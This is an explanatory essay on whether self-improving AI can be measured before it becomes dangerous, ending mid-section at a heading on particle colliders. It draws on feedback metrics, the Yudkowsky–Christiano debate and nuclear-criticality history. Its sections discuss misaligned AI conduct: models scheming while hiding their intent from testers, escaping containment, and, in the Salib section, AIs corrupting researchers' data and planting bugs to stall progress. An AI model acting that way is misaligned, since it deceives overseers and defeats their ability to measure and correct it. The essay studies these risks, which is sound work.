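# Can self-improving AI be measured safely before it becomes an existential risk?

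## What is a self-improving AI system, and what about it could be measured?

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems do part or all of the work of building better AI systems, which then do more of that work. An intelligence explosion is the extreme case, in which years of AI progress happen in months or less. Nobody has observed one, and researchers disagree about whether one is possible. AI companies already use milder forms of recursive self-improvement.

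The argument goes back to I. J. Good, a mathematician who worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Its best-known passage, reprinted in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013), defines this as a machine that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however ...". Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better machine than people can, the better machine could do the same again, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need to make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. An essay on Gizmodo drew attention to this condition,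 which quotations of the passage, including Yudkowsky's, tend to omit.

Yudkowsky separates Good's idea from a general economic speed-up. The economist Robin Hanson modelled an economy in which computers run copies of human minds, and found that it would double in size within months. But no mind in the model is smarter than a person, so the model does not test Good's claim. That claim depends on whether a gain in intelligence leads to a further gain, and how large the further gain is. Yudkowsky calls this the return on cognitive reinvestment.

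An existential risk could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Turchin and Denkenberger (2018), in *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI and their Implications for AI Safety*, summarise a scenario in which a self-improving system improves until its makers can no longer change its goals, and then surpasses human ability altogether. Losing control of such a system counts as an existential risk because no one could then correct a mistake in its goals.

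### What improves, and who does the improving

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, defines recursive self-improvement very broadly. The definition covers cases where people still do almost all of the work and cases where AI does all of it, as well as systems that rewrite their own files and systems that build entirely new ones. The gains may explode, only multiply the speed of progress, or fizzle out. By this definition, recursive self-improvement began years ago. Ord's examples include a 2016 project in which AI found better methods for training neural networks, and a 2022 project in which it found a faster way to multiply matrices, the operation on which neural networks spend most of their time. Because the definition is so broad, a report that recursive self-improvement "has begun" is not very informative unless it also specifies how much of the work AI does and what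 results from it.

The oldest picture of self-improving AI is a program that edits itself. Yampolskiy's *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015) surveys such programs. A modest example is a compiler, which translates human-written code into machine instructions and can optimise its own code. The gain is around 20 per cent and then levels off, according to a 2018 draft of *Levels of Self-Improvement* that lists Turchin as sole author. Eurisko, a program from the early 1980s, went further and revised its own rules of thumb. The current equivalent is an AI agent that redesigns its scaffold, the ordinary software that supplies a model with tools and instructions. Ord expects this to bring some gains and then stop, because the model itself stays the same.

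In a second arrangement, a model learns from its own output. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, trained by playing against itself and within hours was better than the best humans. Turchin counts this as learning "without recursion", because the program got better at its games but not at designing programs. Language models now learn in a comparable way, through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A model attempts problems whose answers a computer can check, and training makes it more likely to produce the kind of text that led to correct answers. One model can also help train the next. At the launch of GPT-5, OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck said that the previous model helps generate data to train the next generation, according to Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*.

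A company whose models help build their successors can also be seen as a self-improving system. Turchin described "self-improving organizations" in 2018. His main example was Google, where neural networks designed other neural networks while people handled many of the steps. He noted that the speed of human thought limits such a loop. In 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that improves algorithms, including some used to train the models it runs on. Anthropic has said that its model Claude wrote about 80 per cent of the code the company accepted into its software in May 2026.

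By late 2026, all three arrangements existed, and the company mattered most because it contained the other two. The far end of Ord's range, where AI does the whole job, was still a goal.

That leaves open what the "self" is, a question Salvaggio raises in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (November 2026). He doubts that there is a single thing that improves. He argues that the evidence for acceleration comes largely from tests with automatically checkable answers, which are exactly the tests that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains models for. Code can be checked this way but the choice of a research question mostly can't, so progress in writing code need not bring progress in choosing research questions. He adds that the agents in an AI swarm all share the same training, and that their work will converge without fresh variety from outside.

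As evidence, he cites an experiment by Kirgis and colleagues (2026), who gave AI agents the questions from unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, and had the papers' authors grade the results. The agents managed the engineering but did badly at noticing that an approach had failed and starting again. The experiment comprised only two case studies, so it shows that this weakness exists but not how common it is or how long it will last.

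Salvaggio's point about checkable tasks is sound, but code makes up so much of AI research that a gain confined to code could still speed up the research as a whole. His microphone analogy supports him less than it seems to, because each trip around the loop also makes the sound louder, which is why Ord uses the same analogy to illustrate growth. The resulting howl is one narrow pitch, strongly amplified, and a research loop could likewise gain speed and lose variety at once.

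*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) gives the most workable answer to the question about the "self". It defines the improving unit as the whole research and development system, made up of the models, the people, the computers, the tests, and the procedures by which a company trains and releases a successor. On this view, a human reviewer is part of the loop, possibly the slowest part, and doesn't break it. One could then try to test Salvaggio's objection by measuring how much of a model's contribution remains after it passes through all the other parts.

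### Level, rate and feedback

Three properties of such a system are easy to run together.

The **capability level** is how well a system performs on a fixed set of tasks at a fixed cost. Burtsev instead holds performance fixed and measures how far the cost falls. For each task, he takes the lowest cost of completing it to a given standard at the start date, divides it by the lowest cost today, and takes the natural logarithm. The level is the weighted average of these logarithms. If the set has two equally weighted tasks, and the cost of one has fallen from $100 to $50 while the cost of the other hasn't changed, the level has risen by half of ln 2, or about 0.35. The level describes progress on the chosen tasks, and Burtsev warns that it is "not a universal scalar measure of intelligence".

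The **rate of improvement** is how fast the level rises. More chips, more staff, a lucky idea and help from AI all raise the rate, so measuring it alone does not show which of them was responsible.

**Feedback strength** is how much a gain in capability raises the productivity of the research that produces the next gain. Burtsev splits it into two factors. The first is the boost a better model could give to research if there were no obstacles. The second, which he calls operational closure, is the fraction of that boost that gets through the development process. A highly autonomous agent has low closure if its output keeps failing its tests, while a company full of human researchers can have high closure if they check and absorb the AI's work efficiently.

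A hypothetical example shows why feedback should be measured separately. Firms A and B each have a model that scores 100 on the same test and is currently improving by 10 points a year. At firm A, people do all the research, and a better model doesn't speed them up. At firm B, the model helps with the research, and each point gained in one year adds 0.2 points to the gain in every later year. Suppose for now that research doesn't get harder as it advances.

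| End of year | A: gain in the year | A: level | B: gain in the year | B: level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 110 | 10 | 110 |
| 2 | 10 | 120 | 12 | 122 |
| 3 | 10 | 130 | 14.4 | 136.4 |
| 4 | 10 | 140 | 17.3 | 153.7 |
| 5 | 10 | 150 | 20.7 | 174.4 |

After one year the two firms have identical scores and growth. After two years their scores differ by 2 points in about 120, which a noisy test could easily miss. By the fifth year B is improving twice as fast as A. In year one, an observer could have told them apart only by looking inside the firms at what the models contributed to the research.

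Suppose research also gets harder as the easy ideas are used up, so that every point gained lowers the yearly pace by 0.2 points. Firm A's yearly gains fall from 10 points to 8, then 6.4, and so on. Firm B's feedback exactly cancels the growing difficulty, so it gains a steady 10 points every year. Its chart is now the same straight line as firm A's in the table, where firm A had no feedback. Burtsev therefore divides the strength of the feedback by the rate at which further progress gets harder, and calls the result the recursive reproduction number. Firm B's is exactly 1 here. When the number is above 1, small gains amplify from one development cycle to the next, and when it is below 1, they die away. He concludes that rapid growth is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence that the number exceeds 1. His own numerical scenarios use assumed values to demonstrate the mechanism.

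### Why "intelligence" has no agreed scale

The example relies on the assumption that going from 100 to 110 is as much progress as going from 140 to 150. Nobody has established this for intelligence, and there is a more basic problem than whether the points are equal in size.

Researchers don't agree on how to define intelligence when ranking AI systems. Turchin and Denkenberger start from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. François Chollet, whom Ord cites, defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new abilities, so if two systems reach the same score, the one that needed less data or computing power is more intelligent. These definitions can rank the same two systems in opposite orders.

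Even if everyone agreed on the order, the size of the gaps would still be open to dispute. Ord gives the example of chess, where Elo ratings are logarithms of a more basic quantity, the odds of winning. On the usual scale, a 400-point lead means odds of about 10 to 1. A program that gains 400 points every decade is improving linearly by its rating and exponentially by its odds against a fixed opponent, and both descriptions are correct. Reliability behaves similarly. When a system goes from 99 to 99.9 per cent correct, it gains less than one percentage point, but the average number of tasks between its errors grows from 100 to 1,000. Ord points out that the time horizon, a widely used measure of AI progress from the evaluation organisation METR, somewhat resembles such a time between failures. It could go to infinity while the system still lacked abilities that the test doesn't cover.

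The choice of scale also affects how the two firms' growth looks. In percentage terms, firm A's steady gain of 10 points a year in the table becomes slowing growth, from 10 per cent in the first year to about 7 per cent in the fifth. Firm B's growth still speeds up, from 10 per cent to about 13.5 per cent. Claims that AI progress is "accelerating" or "linear" are meaningful only if the scale is specified.

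Turchin and Denkenberger describe three obstacles that a self-improving system would face in measuring its own progress, and its makers would face the same ones. One is the intelligence-measuring problem, in which a single average hides important differences in performance. Suppose one AI completes ten tasks out of ten at difficulty 100, while another completes nine out of ten at difficulty 110 and fails the last one badly. Turchin and Denkenberger give both an average of 100, though the second actually comes to 99. The first could drive a car, where failures must be rare, while the second might do better at research, where the best result matters more than the worst. They propose replacing the single number with a distribution that gives the probability of success on every kind of task. This would describe a system more accurately, but it takes far more work to obtain. It also requires tasks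 of known difficulty, which run out as a system moves past what people have already solved.

The testing problem is that confirming a small improvement takes many trials. If a programmer expects a new version of a chess program to be 1 per cent better than the old one, Turchin and Denkenberger report, more than 10,000 games between the versions are needed to confirm it, with a result of perhaps 5,050 wins to 4,950. Even 10,000 games are too few, because, ignoring draws, two equal programs would produce a result at least that favourable to the new version about one time in six by chance. With four times as many games and the same percentage margin, that chance would fall to roughly one in forty. Chess is also relatively easy to test, since every game ends with a clear result and a home computer can play thousands in a day. Rare failures are harder to measure, because showing that they are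 rare may take thousands or millions of trials. Turchin and Denkenberger expect the amount of testing needed to grow exponentially with the complexity of the system, which would slow self-improvement if the system tested itself properly, though a system or company in a hurry could skip the tests.

A program that overwrites the code it is running may crash, so it is safer for a self-improving AI to make the changes in a copy. This creates the parent-child problem, in which the original system, the parent, has to find out whether the modified copy, the child, is more capable, whether it has new faults, and whether it still holds to the parent's goals. Turchin and Denkenberger imagine the parent as an AI acting alone. In a company, the parent is the staff together with the current model, and the child is the next model, but the testers must still judge something designed to surpass the model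 they already have. If the child is far more capable, a few tests will be enough to show it. However, it will also be harder to control, and the parent needs to be able to shut it down before it can resist.

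## Why might trial and error fail for self-improving AI?

Engineers can learn from failure because they usually survive it. When a program crashes, they find the fault, fix it and run the program again. Some people think self-improving AI is an exception. A short version of their argument appeared in April 2012 on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI risk. It was in the comments on *Muehlhauser-Wang Dialogue*, in which Muehlhauser and Wang (2012) debated whether work on safety has to come before work on capability.

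### Wang's case for learning by experiment

Luke Muehlhauser ran the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Pei Wang, of Temple University, worked on artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with broad, human-like abilities. Both thought AGI might be an existential risk. Muehlhauser wanted the world to speed up safety research and slow down capability research, so that the first superhuman AGI would be safe.

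Wang thought this order should be reversed. He defined intelligence as the ability to adapt to one's surroundings with too little knowledge and too few resources. The goals of such a system change with its experience, whatever goals its designers gave it. Its conduct would therefore depend mainly on its education, and nobody can work out how to educate a system without knowing how it works. He expected researchers to learn most of this "by interacting with baby AGIs", much as parents learn to bring up children, rather than by proving a theory of AI education in advance.

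Wang argued that research on real systems does more for AI safety than theorising about systems nobody has built, but he did not claim that experiments would make AGI safe. Even a well-educated system with agreed goals could do damage through ignorance in a new situation. A guarantee of safety would require goals, knowledge and resources that never change, and he thought such a system would be an ordinary computer with no intelligence.

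Muehlhauser asked whether the same reasoning would justify making the H5N1 bird flu virus deadlier to humans, since that is also research. Wang replied only that nobody yet had evidence or arguments strong enough to justify asking others to slow down. Muehlhauser also pointed out that much safety work, such as finding out what people actually want, can be done without an AGI to experiment on.

One weakness in the comparison with children is that parents stay stronger than their child for years, while a self-improving system might surpass its teachers while they are still teaching it. Wang's own theory also undermines his method, because if experience keeps reshaping a system's goals, studying a baby AGI's goals reveals little about the goals it will have as an adult. One reader also noted that Wang gave reasons to doubt safety theory but none for pressing on with capability research.

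### The minefield

Another reader took from Wang the modest point that even a carefully designed AI may need some testing before launch. A third added that surely no competent programmer would release a complex program untested. A commenter replied that testing a self-improving AI can unintentionally deploy it. Testing the modules one at a time would help only if the testers knew that no single module could improve itself and that a system made of sound modules would also be sound.

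The discussion moved on to a proposal to calculate how long such a program could safely run. The same commenter objected that people would have to understand what self-improvement is before they could measure it, and would have to measure it before they could use a threshold as a safety device. In most fields, people can measure something first and come to understand it as they collect data. But the commenter said that a self-improving process is already an existential risk by the time it exists to be measured. The commenter was fairly sure about this order of work but about little else, and admitted they might be confused about the whole subject.

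Taken literally, the claim is false. A compiler that optimises its own code is a self-improving process, and it endangers nobody. The argument needs a dangerous level of capability, and with that added it has four premises:

1. Overshoot: a self-improving system may reach a dangerous level during the test itself.
2. Irreversibility: nobody can undo the harm that a system at that level does.
3. No transfer: results from systems below that level don't show how systems above it will behave.
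4. No warning: nothing alerts the testers in time to stop.

The conclusion is that people can't make self-improving AI safe by trial and error, and have to understand it first.

Overshoot, irreversibility and the lack of warning are enough to show that a test could end in catastrophe. They don't rule out trial and error, because researchers could experiment on weaker systems and apply what they learn to stronger ones. Ruling that out also requires the premise that these lessons don't transfer. The argument doesn't require overshoot if developers intend to run a dangerously capable system eventually, because the first such run is an experiment even if they don't call it one. Irreversibility and failed transfer are enough to make that run a gamble.

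"Understand it first" also assumes something the list omits, that people can understand such systems without running them. Wang denied this. If he and the commenter are both right, neither experiment nor theory will make the technology safe, and the sensible choice is not to build it.

### Could a system cross the line during a test?

Much depends on what is improving. When a company uses an old model to help train a new one, the improvement happens in steps between releases, and people are involved in each step. Overshoot in the 2012 sense is easier to imagine with a program that rewrites itself unattended. Yudkowsky made a related point in *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster that is now on MIRI's website. His example is AlphaZero, which needed only a day or so to surpass everything humans had learned about the game of Go, and he concludes that nothing holds AI at the human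 level. AlphaZero did not involve recursive self-improvement, but overshoot requires only that capability can rise a long way within one run.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied to the list in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He expects self-improvement to look like ordinary research and development, with AI systems gradually getting better at it and no special threshold at which a system becomes "smart enough to improve itself". A 2023 essay, *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, adds that self-improvement may slow to a stop. For example, a manufacturer that spends $10 million a year making widgets might pay $5 million for a process that is 3 per cent more efficient. The process saves $300,000 a year, so the investment takes more than 16 years to pay for itself and can't fund a runaway series of further improvements. In Burtsev's terms, the recursive reproduction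 number would be below 1.

Slow improvement makes a system less likely to suddenly overshoot the threshold where it becomes dangerous, but the system can still cross that threshold because nobody knows where it is. Slow improvement mainly gives testers more time, which helps only if they know what to look for.

The other way to prevent overshoot is to contain the test. In 2012 a reader argued that people clever enough to engineer an advanced intelligence would also be able to engineer restraints for it. The commenter doubted this for systems that people train without understanding them. After a thousand dull failures, someone on the team would switch off the firewall because it seemed pointless. (How well companies have actually contained their tests is a separate matter.)

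Perfect isolation would also make the experiment useless, because nobody could learn from it. Some output has to reach people, and if the system is much smarter than they are, they may not understand what they are looking at. The commenter compared this to monkeys keeping a human in a cave. The monkeys want the human to make them better food and toys, so they bring objects from the jungle. They watch the entrance and overlook the machine gun that the human is assembling at the back.

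### Is the harm really permanent?

One reader in 2012 compared a rogue AI to an escaped criminal. Escaped criminals do some damage, but they don't build empires that rival governments, because society is far stronger than they are. The reader expected this to stay true as society automates. Someone else brought up successful revolutions, in which a small part of society overpowered the rest.

Christiano shares part of the reader's view. He thinks it very unlikely that the first serious failure would be an AI wiping out humanity with nanotechnology, because less capable systems would already have caused more mundane disasters or transformed human research. But he also believes that AI could irreversibly disempower humanity, possibly in an abrupt coup, and that people would have little hope of keeping control if extremely powerful unaligned systems were already running on a server farm. A critical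 review in Lawfare says that a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares leaves questions open, including whether a misaligned AI would really succeed in overthrowing humanity.

The premise holds if the dangerous level means the level at which a hostile system would win. How wide the range below that level is remains an open question. A system in that range might leak private data, steal money or shut down a hospital, but it couldn't stop people from repairing the fault afterwards. Trial and error still works throughout that range, though the errors may be expensive and some will kill people.

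### Do lessons from weaker systems carry over?

Whether trial and error can work is the main point of dispute. Yudkowsky argues in MIRI's list that people have to get alignment right on the "first critical try", the first time they run a system capable enough for misalignment to kill everyone. By alignment he means getting an AI to pursue goals its makers can live with, and he would settle for a fair chance that anyone survives. He grants that people can gather "all sorts of information" from weaker systems first, and he thinks they could solve the problem with a century of unlimited retries.

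Yudkowsky doubts that trial and error will provide enough information. Developers train a model by letting it act, grading the result and adjusting the model. They can't do this with actions that would kill the graders, so good behaviour learned where mistakes are harmless has to carry over to situations where they are deadly. A stronger system also has options that a weaker one lacked, such as deceiving its testers. Suppose, Yudkowsky says, that this kind of deception is the median problem in order of appearance. Then about half of the problems with superintelligence will appear only after it. That fraction follows from the supposition, since nobody has counted the problems. To study the later problems in advance, researchers would have to predict all of them, reproduce them in weaker systems, and find solutions that still work in stronger ones.

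Yudkowsky and Soares restated the argument in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They divide history into Before, when AI can't yet kill everyone or resist having its goals changed, and After, when it would succeed if it tried. Supplementary text from the book's website, which appears in the LessWrong discussion of *A non review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes a plan to make a co-worker called Bob the dictator of a country. To test him, his colleagues first make him mock dictator of a town and watch whether he abuses his power. But Bob knows that the townspeople can beat him up and take the job away, so his good behaviour there is poor evidence of what he'd do with an army. Likewise, researchers can simulate an opportunity to take over, but their conclusions depend on an untested theory of how the AI will think when the opportunity is real. Developing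 AI more gradually doesn't remove the difference between failures people can learn from and the case where "failure kills the observer".

Christiano accepts that there will be a first critical try, but he objects that Yudkowsky often moves from there to the claim that nothing about alignment can be learned before it. This is a little unfair, because Yudkowsky explicitly says the opposite in his list, though several of his arguments do imply that researchers can learn very little from weaker systems. Christiano thinks they can learn a lot. Researchers have small-scale models of alignment failure, and standards for understanding a network's inner workings that they can't yet meet. They can also study deception in advance. He sees no reason for one great leap from weak to strong systems, because developers can keep training a system as its intelligence gradually rises. The weaker systems can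 also help with alignment research along the way.

A commenter in the 2025 discussion pointed out that a machine built in America usually works in Australia, so a difference between two environments doesn't by itself show that what works in one will fail in the other. Another replied that the difference here obviously matters, because an AI that can win has a reason to turn on people that a weaker AI mostly lacks.

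Some invented numbers illustrate the appeal of gradual development. Suppose a company plans twenty models, each a little stronger than the last, and only the twentieth could take over. A safety method that works on one model has a 95 per cent chance of working on the next. If the company jumped straight from the first model to the twentieth, the method would have to keep working across nineteen steps, and the chance of that is about 38 per cent. If it instead built every model in turn and fixed the method whenever it failed, only the final step would be untested, and the method would have a 95 per cent chance of working on the twentieth model.

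But the calculation assumes that the last step is like the others. Suppose the models have been misaligned all along and behave well only because they can't yet overpower humans. If they hide this perfectly, nineteen clean tests are no evidence of safety, since safe models would produce the same record. If a misaligned model reveals itself in one test out of ten, it has only about a 14 per cent chance of passing all nineteen, so a safe model is roughly 7 times as likely to produce a clean record. If it reveals itself in only one test out of a hundred, it has an 83 per cent chance of passing them all, and a clean record is very little evidence of safety.

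Much depends on how often a scheming model would slip and reveal its intentions. An alignment researcher in the 2025 discussion expects frequent slips, and finds it implausible that models would hide their intentions flawlessly while still making mistakes at everything else. An opponent replied that developers will correct the scheming they catch, which may leave only scheming they can't detect. Monitoring gets its final test only when takeover is possible, and if it fails then, nobody can improve it and try again. Experiments on weaker systems can estimate the slip rate, at least for the kinds of scheming researchers know how to provoke, but they can't establish that the rate will stay the same when takeover is possible.

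I would put less weight on the premise than Yudkowsky does.

The gap he describes is real, but its size depends on facts about AI systems that experiments can partly uncover. The list takes for granted that experiments will uncover too little.

### Would anything give a warning?

The researcher who expects slips also expects warnings before a disaster. Models already do real-world work, and their tasks get longer and carry more responsibility each year, so a growing tendency to pursue hidden goals should cause larger and larger failures well before one that kills everybody. If disaster comes anyway, it will be because people "had many shots and missed them all". Christiano adds that training rewards impressive results, so it works against any system that hides its abilities and waits. He concludes that people will have seen an AI do something slightly less impressive before one can design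 molecular machines.

An AI could also give people a warning by trying to take over too early. One participant in the 2025 discussion suggested that a system with a 10 per cent chance of success might try at once, because it expects stronger successors to replace it. The attempt would probably fail, and people would learn from it.

But warnings help only if people act on them, and Christiano is much more pessimistic about that. He says there may be no "fire alarm", meaning no event that persuades everyone of the danger. Companies can probably build valuable products without solving alignment, so the market won't force them to solve it in time. He thinks this makes the problem far harder for institutions, though not for science.

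*The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* recommends watching, among other things, whether AI moves beyond routine coding to work such as improving training algorithms. AI was not yet doing this in 2023. AlphaEvolve was doing some of it by 2025, but that doesn't settle whether a takeoff is coming, because the essay treats such work as necessary but not sufficient for one. It is therefore more defensible to say that the warnings may be ambiguous, and that people may explain them away, than to say that no warning will come.

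### Might an AI decline to improve itself?

Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, attacks the argument from another side. The usual reasoning is that almost any goal is easier to reach with more ability, so an AI that can improve itself will do so. Salib, a law professor, replies that a more capable successor threatens the existing AI for the same reasons that a more capable AI threatens people. (He talks of what an AI wants or fears, but says that nothing depends on its having real feelings.)

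His example is an AI whose training rewards it for making paper clips. It might build a stronger AI and copy its own reward rule into it. If the rule rewards each system only for the clips it makes itself, the two will compete for metal. Sharing a single rule doesn't solve the problem, because a system can learn a goal that differs from the one its training rewarded. The first AI may have come to value bending metal, while the second discovers that casting clips is faster and comes to value casting. The second AI would then be a disaster by the first AI's values, even though it is an improvement under the reward rule.

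There is experimental evidence that systems learn the wrong goal in this way. Researchers trained an AI in a virtual world where chests always outnumbered keys, and rewarded it only for using the keys to open chests. They then moved it to a world with twice as many keys as chests, where it collected all the keys, including those it had no use for.

Salib argues that what an AI does depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: seeing the risk, improving itself, and aligning its successor. He considers all six possible orders and thinks this one is the most likely. Seeing the risk seems easiest, since ordinary people can do it, while nobody has solved alignment. In that case, an AI at about the human level would refuse to improve itself until it had solved alignment, and progress would level off for a time, "at least if AIs have their way".

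This would make overshoot less likely for an AI that acts on its own initiative. It helps much less when companies tell models to work on their successors, as they do now. Salib acknowledges that humans could push capability past the human level without any AI choosing it, and he sets aside narrow tools that people use for AI research because those tools have no view of their own goals.

His scenario could also make self-improvement harder to measure. He suggests that AIs that wanted to stop progress might corrupt researchers' data, plant bugs in their code and produce illusory results. He counts this as possible good news, since it could delay a superintelligence. But if measured AI progress stalled, the systems being tested might have caused it.

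### Where the argument holds

The minefield argument holds for systems that could take over if they tried. People can't learn from a failure of such a system, and Christiano, who disputes most of Yudkowsky's list, agrees that they have to get it right the first time. With less capable systems, people can make a mistake, find out why and try again. Self-improvement alone doesn't make a system capable of taking over, so the 2012 claim that any self-improving process is already an existential risk is too strong.

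The reader arguing with the commenter in 2012 had already drawn a milder conclusion. A reliable theory might show that AIs with the abilities of a dog or a chimpanzee can't improve themselves dangerously. People could then build and use those AIs, and test their theories about stronger systems on them. Theory and experiment would advance together, with theory setting the limits of each new experiment.

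Nobody knows where the dangerous region begins. It may not have a single starting point, since skills such as hacking and designing weapons are likely to arrive at different times, and a system's access to money, machines and people matters as well as its ability. Testers who want to stay outside the region have to keep a margin below the lowest level at which it might plausibly start. The size of that margin depends on how much one run can raise a system's capability and how accurately testers can measure that capability.

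## How have other dangers been assessed before anyone could safely test them?

People who want to stay safely below a dangerous level have to estimate where it is without reaching it. Physicists have done this several times. In 1942 they could approach the danger in small steps and measure how far away it still was. In other cases they had to rely on calculation alone, and at least once they were badly wrong.

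### Chicago Pile-1

Enrico Fermi's group built Chicago Pile-1, the first nuclear reactor, by piling up graphite bricks and uranium lumps under the stands of a University of Chicago sports field. When a uranium nucleus splits, it releases neutrons, and some of these split other nuclei. The multiplication factor k is the average number of neutrons that each neutron produces in the next generation. When k is below 1, every chain of splitting nuclei dies out, and when it is above 1, the chains grow. k rises as the pile gets bigger because a smaller share of the neutrons escapes through its surface.

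Uranium gives off a few neutrons spontaneously, so short chains run even in a pile too small to sustain a reaction. These chains let physicists measure k while the pile is still safe. One starting neutron leads, on average, to k neutrons in the next generation and k² in the one after that, so the total is M = 1 + k + k² + ... = 1/(1 − k). With k = 0.5, the total, including the starting neutron, is 2. With k = 0.9 it is 10, and with k = 0.99 it is 100.

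M is hard to extrapolate because it rises slowly for a long time and then shoots up. Its inverse, 1/M, is much easier because it equals 1 − k, which is 0.5, 0.1 and 0.01 in the three examples. If every new layer of bricks adds the same amount to k, the values of 1/M lie on a straight line, and experimenters can extend it with a ruler to find the layer at which it will reach zero. At that layer k equals 1 and the pile is critical, meaning that the reaction can sustain itself.

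*Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction* (Fermi, 1952) describes a version of this method that allows for the pile's changing size. Every night the group left indium foil near the centre, and in the morning they measured the radioactivity, A, that the neutrons had produced in it. They divided the square of the pile's effective radius, R², by A. Like 1/M, this ratio falls to zero at the critical size. The table gives some of their readings. The last column is a new calculation, based on a straight line through each reading and the one in the row above.

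| Layers built | A (counts per minute) | R²/A | Layer at which the line reaches zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 42 | 390 | – |
| 25 | 148 | 270 | 48 |
| 36 | 470 | 149 | 50 |
| 45 | 1,360 | 70 | 53 |
| 51 | 4,400 | 25 | 54 |
| 54 | 12,400 | 9.5 | 56 |

Fermi's curve reached zero at about layer 56. The group stopped building at layer 57, where k was about 1.0006 with all the control strips removed.

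The readings don't quite form a straight line, and the early ones put the critical layer about eight layers too low. This error was harmless because it would only have made the builders careful too soon, and later readings corrected it. If the line had bent the other way, the early readings would have put the critical layer too high, and the builders would have thought they could safely add more layers than they could.

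The group needed these readings because its earlier estimates were not accurate enough. Fermi recalled, in an account on the Nuclear Museum website, that they first built and tested thirty piles too small to sustain a reaction. The values of k they calculated from these tests were too low by about 0.003 or 0.004, at least five times the 0.0006 by which k in the finished pile exceeded 1. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the US government's official account of the bomb project, reports that the pile became critical at three quarters of the height that the most cautious estimates called for. Builders who trusted those estimates and took no readings would have passed the critical point without expecting it.

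Fermi's team also guarded against a mistake in the readings. Well before the pile reached the critical layer, they put strips of cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, into slots in it. Any one strip was enough to keep k below 1, and they removed the strips once a day to check their progress. On 1 December, as Atomic Archive's *Computations Forecast Success* recounts, Walter Zinn and Herbert Anderson were certain that the pile would sustain a chain reaction once the rods came out. They locked the rods in place and waited for Fermi.

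The next day they deliberately made the reaction self-sustaining, and they could do so safely because it grew slowly. Most neutrons leave at the moment a nucleus splits, but under 1 per cent come from the fragments, seconds to a minute later. At k = 1.0006 the immediate neutrons alone could not sustain the reaction, so it could grow only as the late ones arrived. Fermi found that the intensity doubled about once a minute with all the cadmium out. If every neutron had come out at once, the intensity would have doubled in little more than a second, because doubling would have taken about 1,150 generations and a generation in graphite lasts roughly a thousandth of a second. The pile reached about half a watt before the automatic safety rods stopped it.

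This protection fails if k exceeds 1 by more than the share of late neutrons. The immediate neutrons can then sustain the reaction by themselves, and nobody can push in a rod by hand in time. Fermi's group therefore depended on accurate measurements as well as on the delay.

### Would a nuclear explosion ignite the atmosphere?

While working on the bomb, Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might heat the air so much that nuclei in it would fuse. The energy released might heat the surrounding air and spread the reaction around the world. He took the problem to other physicists, including Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division, according to Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. They couldn't increase the reaction gradually, as Fermi had with his pile, so they had to settle the question by calculation.

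The fullest version of the argument is LA-602, a report that Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote in 1946, a year after the first bomb test. They reasoned that the reaction can spread only if the hot air gains energy faster than it loses it. The air gains energy from fusion, mainly between nitrogen nuclei, and loses it mostly through electrons, which take energy from the nuclei and radiate it away. LA-602 compares the two rates over a wide range of temperatures.

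Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the physicists assumed the worst. They treated each nucleus as a target of its full geometric size and assumed that every hit at high energy caused a reaction and released 17.7 million electronvolts, the energy from a reaction that throws out a helium nucleus. Two nitrogen nuclei release more energy if they merge completely, but the physicists left that reaction out because it is rare and gives off gamma rays, whose energy would not help the reaction spread.

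The losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature, but only by a factor of about 1.6 at the worst one, around a hundred billion degrees. A bomb would have to heat a ball of air more than 50 metres in radius to that temperature. According to the summary quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, such a bomb would have a volume of more than 1,000 cubic metres, and even then the electrons would lose further energy by scattering light, making a chain reaction impossible.

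The method worked because the physicists needed only an upper limit on the fusion rate, not its true value, and they could get that limit from well-tested physics. But at the end of the report they conceded that some less simple kind of burning might be possible, and they asked for more work because their argument was complicated and had little experimental support. Later bomb tests fit their conclusion but don't test the thin margin, since no bomb has heated nearly that much air to such a temperature.

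### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, in the Marshall Islands. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) reports that the designers predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

The bomb's fuel contained two forms of lithium. The designers counted on lithium-6 to produce tritium, which fuses easily, when neutrons hit it. They assumed lithium-7 would do almost nothing. In the explosion, fast neutrons broke the lithium-7 apart, which also produced tritium. According to Ord and colleagues, this neglected reaction accounted for most of the explosion's energy. They call the mistake a failure of the model, because the designers understood the underlying theory but applied it to too few reactions.

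Pessimism like that in LA-602 would not have fixed this, because doubling the rate of every reaction in the designers' calculation would still have left out lithium-7. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller tried to guard against such an omission by also considering reactions with protons, including those in steam from a heated ocean. But nobody can be certain that a list of possible reactions is complete.

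The fallout from Bravo was a disaster for the people in its path, but the bomb's designers survived, found the reaction they had missed, and included it in later calculations. If LA-602 had left out something equally important, nobody might have survived to correct it.

### Particle colliders

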